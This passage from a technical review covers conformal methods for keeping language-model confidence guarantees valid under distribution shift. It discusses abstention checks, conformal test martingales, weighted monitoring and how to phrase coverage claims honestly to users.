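*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies such a check before a language model translates instructions for robots into formal logic. A robot can act on only one formula, so the method returns a single formula or declines. It declines before translating if the instruction's distance from a reference set gives a p-value below 0.05. Otherwise the model translates the instruction, and the method scores the formula by translating it back into English and checking whether repeated translations agree. As in conformal abstention, a calibrated threshold limits the probability that the system accepts a formula and the formula is also wrong.

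They tested the method with GPT-5.2, which got nearly half of the formulas wrong before any selection. The instructions had three levels of complexity. They set the threshold on one level to keep the risk within 10%, then applied it unchanged to another. Without the distance check, the risk exceeded the limit in all six shifts, at 10.9% to 15.1%. The check reduced the risk in five of them and brought it within the limit in four.

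In the remaining shift, the risk stayed at 15.1%. The threshold was set on the most complex instructions and tested on intermediate ones. These were too similar for the check to distinguish, so it declined nothing that the threshold would have accepted. In four other shifts, it declined between 5% and 16% of instructions that the threshold would have accepted. Between 39% and 72% of the translations of these declined instructions were wrong, so the check also discarded many correct ones. The paper acknowledges that no method can detect every shift from a finite sample. The developer therefore has to assume that the check will catch any important shift, instead of assuming that nothing has shifted.

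In *SConU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) rank questions by the model's uncertainty instead of by distance. Their method declines a new question if few calibration questions left the model as uncertain. They tested it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro and a target miss rate of 28%. They set the target this high because, in at least one subject, about 27% of questions had no correct answer among the model's samples. Without this check, a threshold set on psychology questions led to miss rates above the target in most of the 13 other subjects, including 83% in maths. With the check, the miss rate in maths fell to 15%.

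If the check had restored exchangeability, the miss rate should have been near 28%. A rate of 15% suggests that the check left mainly easier questions, which is useful but doesn't provide the same guarantee. The check also can't detect questions on which the model is confidently wrong.

Wang and colleagues set the p-value cut-off equal to the target miss rate of 28%, so the check may decline up to 28% of familiar questions. If the prediction sets for those questions were all correct, the miss rate among the remaining familiar questions could reach 0.28/0.72, or 39%. With a 10% target and a 5% cut-off, it could reach 0.10/0.95, or 10.5%.

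Some subjects still missed the target, so the researchers added a stricter version, SConU-Pro, which counts a calibration question only if its prediction set contained the correct answer. All subjects then met the target. However, the limit on declined familiar questions can't still hold in general, although the paper states that it does. The new count is never higher than the old one, so the p-values can fall but never rise. If the 28% of calibration questions whose sets lacked the correct answer were also the most uncertain, the check would decline about 56% of familiar questions.

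### Betting against exchangeability

Checking questions one at a time can't settle whether the stream as a whole has changed, because 10,000 familiar questions will produce about 500 flags even if nothing has changed. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) recommends conformal test martingales for testing the whole stream. Vovk (2019) writes in *Testing randomness* that all the methods then known for testing exchangeability continuously were based on these martingales.

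A conformal test martingale treats the test as a series of bets. Each new case gets a p-value from the rank of its score among all the scores so far. If the cases are exchangeable, and random draws break any ties, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and don't depend on one another. Imagine a tester who starts with a capital of 1 and, before each case, bets on whether the p-value will be low or high. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, multiply the capital by

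1 + ε(*p* − 0.5)

The tester sets ε to −1 to bet on a low p-value, to 1 to bet on a high one, and to 0 to avoid betting. Under exchangeability the average p-value is 0.5, so every bet is fair and no strategy can make the capital grow on average. After a shift towards unfamiliar questions, low p-values become common and a tester who bets on them gains capital. If every p-value were 0.2, the capital would grow by 30% per question and pass 100 after 18 questions.

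A large capital is evidence against exchangeability because of Ville's inequality:

P(the capital ever reaches *c*) ≤ 1/*c*

If the cases remain exchangeable, an alarm set to go off when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off, however long the test runs and however often the developer checks it. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) adds that the decision to stop may depend only on the p-values, not on the raw data. A developer who reads the questions and stops the test when something looks suspicious loses the guarantee.

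Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict quality ratings of white wines, then switched to red wines. With the alarm threshold at 100, the alarm took a median of 55 red wines to go off when the score was a neural network's prediction error, and 156 when it was the error of another type of model. When the score was only each wine's distance from the training wines, without using the ratings, it took 29.

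These tests began soon after calibration, which favours the method because the tester's capital tends to shrink while nothing changes and then has to recover before it can reach 100. After a shift, the new cases also join the comparison pool and gradually come to look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) avoids both problems by comparing each case with a fixed reference set and reserving some capital for a new bettor at every step. One bettor therefore always starts right after the shift with its share intact.

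They proved that the delay then grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period, and that no method with the same lifelong limit on false alarms can do essentially better. In the example where capital grows by 30% per question, a quiet period of 10,000 questions would add roughly 35 questions to the delay. When shifts came after 4,000 to 8,000 quiet cases in tests with synthetic data and corrupted images, their method detected them two to five times faster than earlier methods.

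A fixed reference set has a drawback too, because its p-values are slightly inaccurate and the bets have to allow for this. With 1,000 reference cases and the simplest allowance, at 95% confidence, a bet gains only when the p-value is more than about 0.04 from 0.5, so a small enough shift may never set off the alarm.

### Alarms that allow for a new mix of questions

A test of exchangeability can also raise an alarm when the change is harmless, such as when users start asking easier questions and coverage rises. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore weights the calibration cases by estimated density ratios before computing each p-value. The test is then of the joint hypothesis that the estimated weights are correct and that the relation between question and answer hasn't changed. Developers who rely on weighting can use this to test its assumptions.

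WATCH runs this weighted martingale alongside an ordinary one that sees only the inputs. When the ordinary martingale detects a change, the system starts estimating weights. The two together suggest what has happened:

- If only the input martingale has risen, the mix has changed and the weights seem to correct for it.
- If both have risen, the mix has probably changed too much for the weights to correct.
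- If only the weighted martingale has risen, the correct answers have probably changed.

The diagnosis is uncertain because a martingale that hasn't risen may only be slow to rise. A correction to the paper added to its general theory the assumption that a shift may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. Simple covariate shift satisfies this assumption.

In a test on medical spending, Prinster and colleagues shifted the mix of people after 500 cases. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though coverage of the ordinary prediction intervals rose above the 90% target. The weighted martingale raised no alarm, and the weighted intervals became narrower while keeping their coverage. On three datasets where the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, the weighted martingale took 116 to 190 cases on average to raise an alarm, compared with 537 to 803 for tests that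 tracked the miss rate directly. The experiments used tables of numbers and small images, so they did not show how well the weights would work for text.

### What an alarm can see without the correct answers

The weighted martingale, like any alarm based on misses, needs the correct answer to each case. Labels for a chatbot's answers are scarce, so a developer has to know what an alarm without them would fail to detect.

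| What the alarm watches | Labels needed | New kinds of question | New answers to the same questions | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of questions from old ones | No | Often detects them | Cannot detect them | May raise an alarm |
| Nonconformity scores of correct answers | Yes | Detects them if the scores change | Detects them if the scores change | May raise an alarm |
| Misses | Yes | Detects them if misses rise enough | Detects them if misses rise enough | Rarely raises an alarm |

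*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes an alarm that uses only the inputs and is meant to go off only when errors increase. This could reduce needless alarms, but the alarm would still miss a change in the correct answers to the same questions.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the model, the retrieval system, the tools and the rules for refusals as sources of drift besides questions and answers. An alarm based on question distance can't detect any of these. Systems that keep learning while in use pose a further difficulty, according to *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), because they produce the scores that the alarm assumes to be exchangeable.

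*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) proposes monitoring the error rate using whatever labels arrive, even late ones. Dubey and Huo apply this idea to prediction sets from language models. Their tester bets that the miss rate exceeds *b*, the highest rate that the calibration data can't rule out. With a stake of 1, a miss multiplies the tester's capital by 2 − *b* and a hit multiplies it by 1 − *b*, so the capital can grow on average only if the miss rate is above *b*.

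In tests with a small Qwen2.5 model on MMLU-Pro, the alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful shift and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless shift or no shift. In simulations where the scores changed but the misses did not, an ordinary martingale raised an alarm in up to 97% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the paper's method.

But the absence of an alarm doesn't confirm that the advertised miss rate still holds. In one experiment with a 10% target and 100 calibration questions, the alarm allowed a miss rate of up to 17.5%, so the rate could rise from 10% to 17% without setting it off. Even when the miss rate exceeds the allowance, detection takes time. In simulations with an allowance of 10%, a miss rate of 12.3% set off the alarm within 5,000 questions in only 60% of runs.

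An operator who replaces the model knows without an alarm that something has changed. When Dubey and Huo swapped in a weaker model but calibrated with the old model's scores, the miss rate was 16.4%. Calibrating on 100 fresh questions with the new model lowered it to 9.9%.

### True and false sentences for five situations

If the data have not shifted, the guarantee supports a sentence about the procedure but not about an individual answer. If they may have shifted, the sentence must also specify which questions the rate applies to. The table assumes a 90% target, a calibration set and a test from March, and a system that shows users a list of possible answers.

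| Situation | True sentence | Tempting false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | "On questions like those in our March test, about 90% of our lists contain the right answer. Our monitor has found no change since." | "Our monitor has found no change, so 90% of our lists still contain the right answer." |
| Covariate shift with estimated weights | "If our estimate of this month's mix of questions is right and the answers haven't changed, about 90% of this month's lists contain the right answer." | "We have adjusted for this month's questions, so 90% of our lists contain the right answer." |
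| Long-run guarantee with feedback | "Over our first 10,000 questions, between 89% and 91% of our lists will contain the right answer." | "There is a 90% chance that this list contains the right answer." |
| Alarm | "Our monitor has found strong evidence of a change since our March test, so the 90% from that test may no longer apply." | "Fewer than 90% of our lists now contain the right answer." |
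| No information | "In our March test, 90% of our lists contained the right answer. We don't know the rate for questions like yours." | "90% of our lists contain the right answer." |

The false sentences misstate what the developer has established, even though the rate may well still be 90% when there has been no alarm. The sentence about an alarm is too pessimistic, because an alarm based on distances or scores may reflect a change that left coverage intact or improved it.

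The third row needs no reference population from March because it relies on adaptive updating with a step size of 0.01, under the conditions described earlier.

### Whether to qualify the number, renew it or withhold it

The true sentences in the table have between 17 and 26 words, whereas "I am 90% sure" has four. A chatbot could print one of the longer sentences at the start of a conversation, but people would soon stop reading it if it appeared after every answer. Many readers would also miss the conditions if they were behind a link, since only about half of the participants in Wintle and colleagues' experiment used links or pop-up definitions.

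A shorter version is "March test: 9 in 10 lists had the right answer." Because this reports a past result, it stays true whatever happens afterwards, but readers also get no warning when the result stops being relevant. They will probably apply it to the list on the screen.

A person asking about a rash also can't judge whether the developer has estimated a density ratio correctly, so they can't act on the condition in the second row. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the system can make more use of it, because the hospital can compare its own patients with the reference population. Conditional guarantees therefore belong mainly in what developers tell operators.

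For users, the better option is often to update the number by recalibrating on, say, 99 randomly chosen questions from this week. An expert who spent ten minutes on each question would need about two working days. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) likewise suggests collecting a new representative calibration set for each setting. After an alarm, the sample must include only questions asked since the change, because a mixture of old and new questions would not represent either period.

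Frequent renewal makes high-confidence promises harder to keep. Dubey and Huo calculate that if a developer issues 100 certificates, each with a 5% risk of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can exceed 99%. Splitting a single 5% risk among all the certificates avoids this, but each must then allow a higher miss rate or use more labels.

Where nobody can supply labels quickly, the system should respond to an alarm by replacing the number with a statement like "I can't say how reliable this is," because people hear confidence in an unhedged answer. This statement is short enough to repeat and requires no assumption about what has shifted. But the system will still have shown an outdated number until the alarm went off. If the alarm monitors only the questions, that number could stay on screen indefinitely after the answers change. A developer can limit this by giving the number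 an expiry date and removing it if no fresh labels have arrived by then, whether or not an alarm has gone off.
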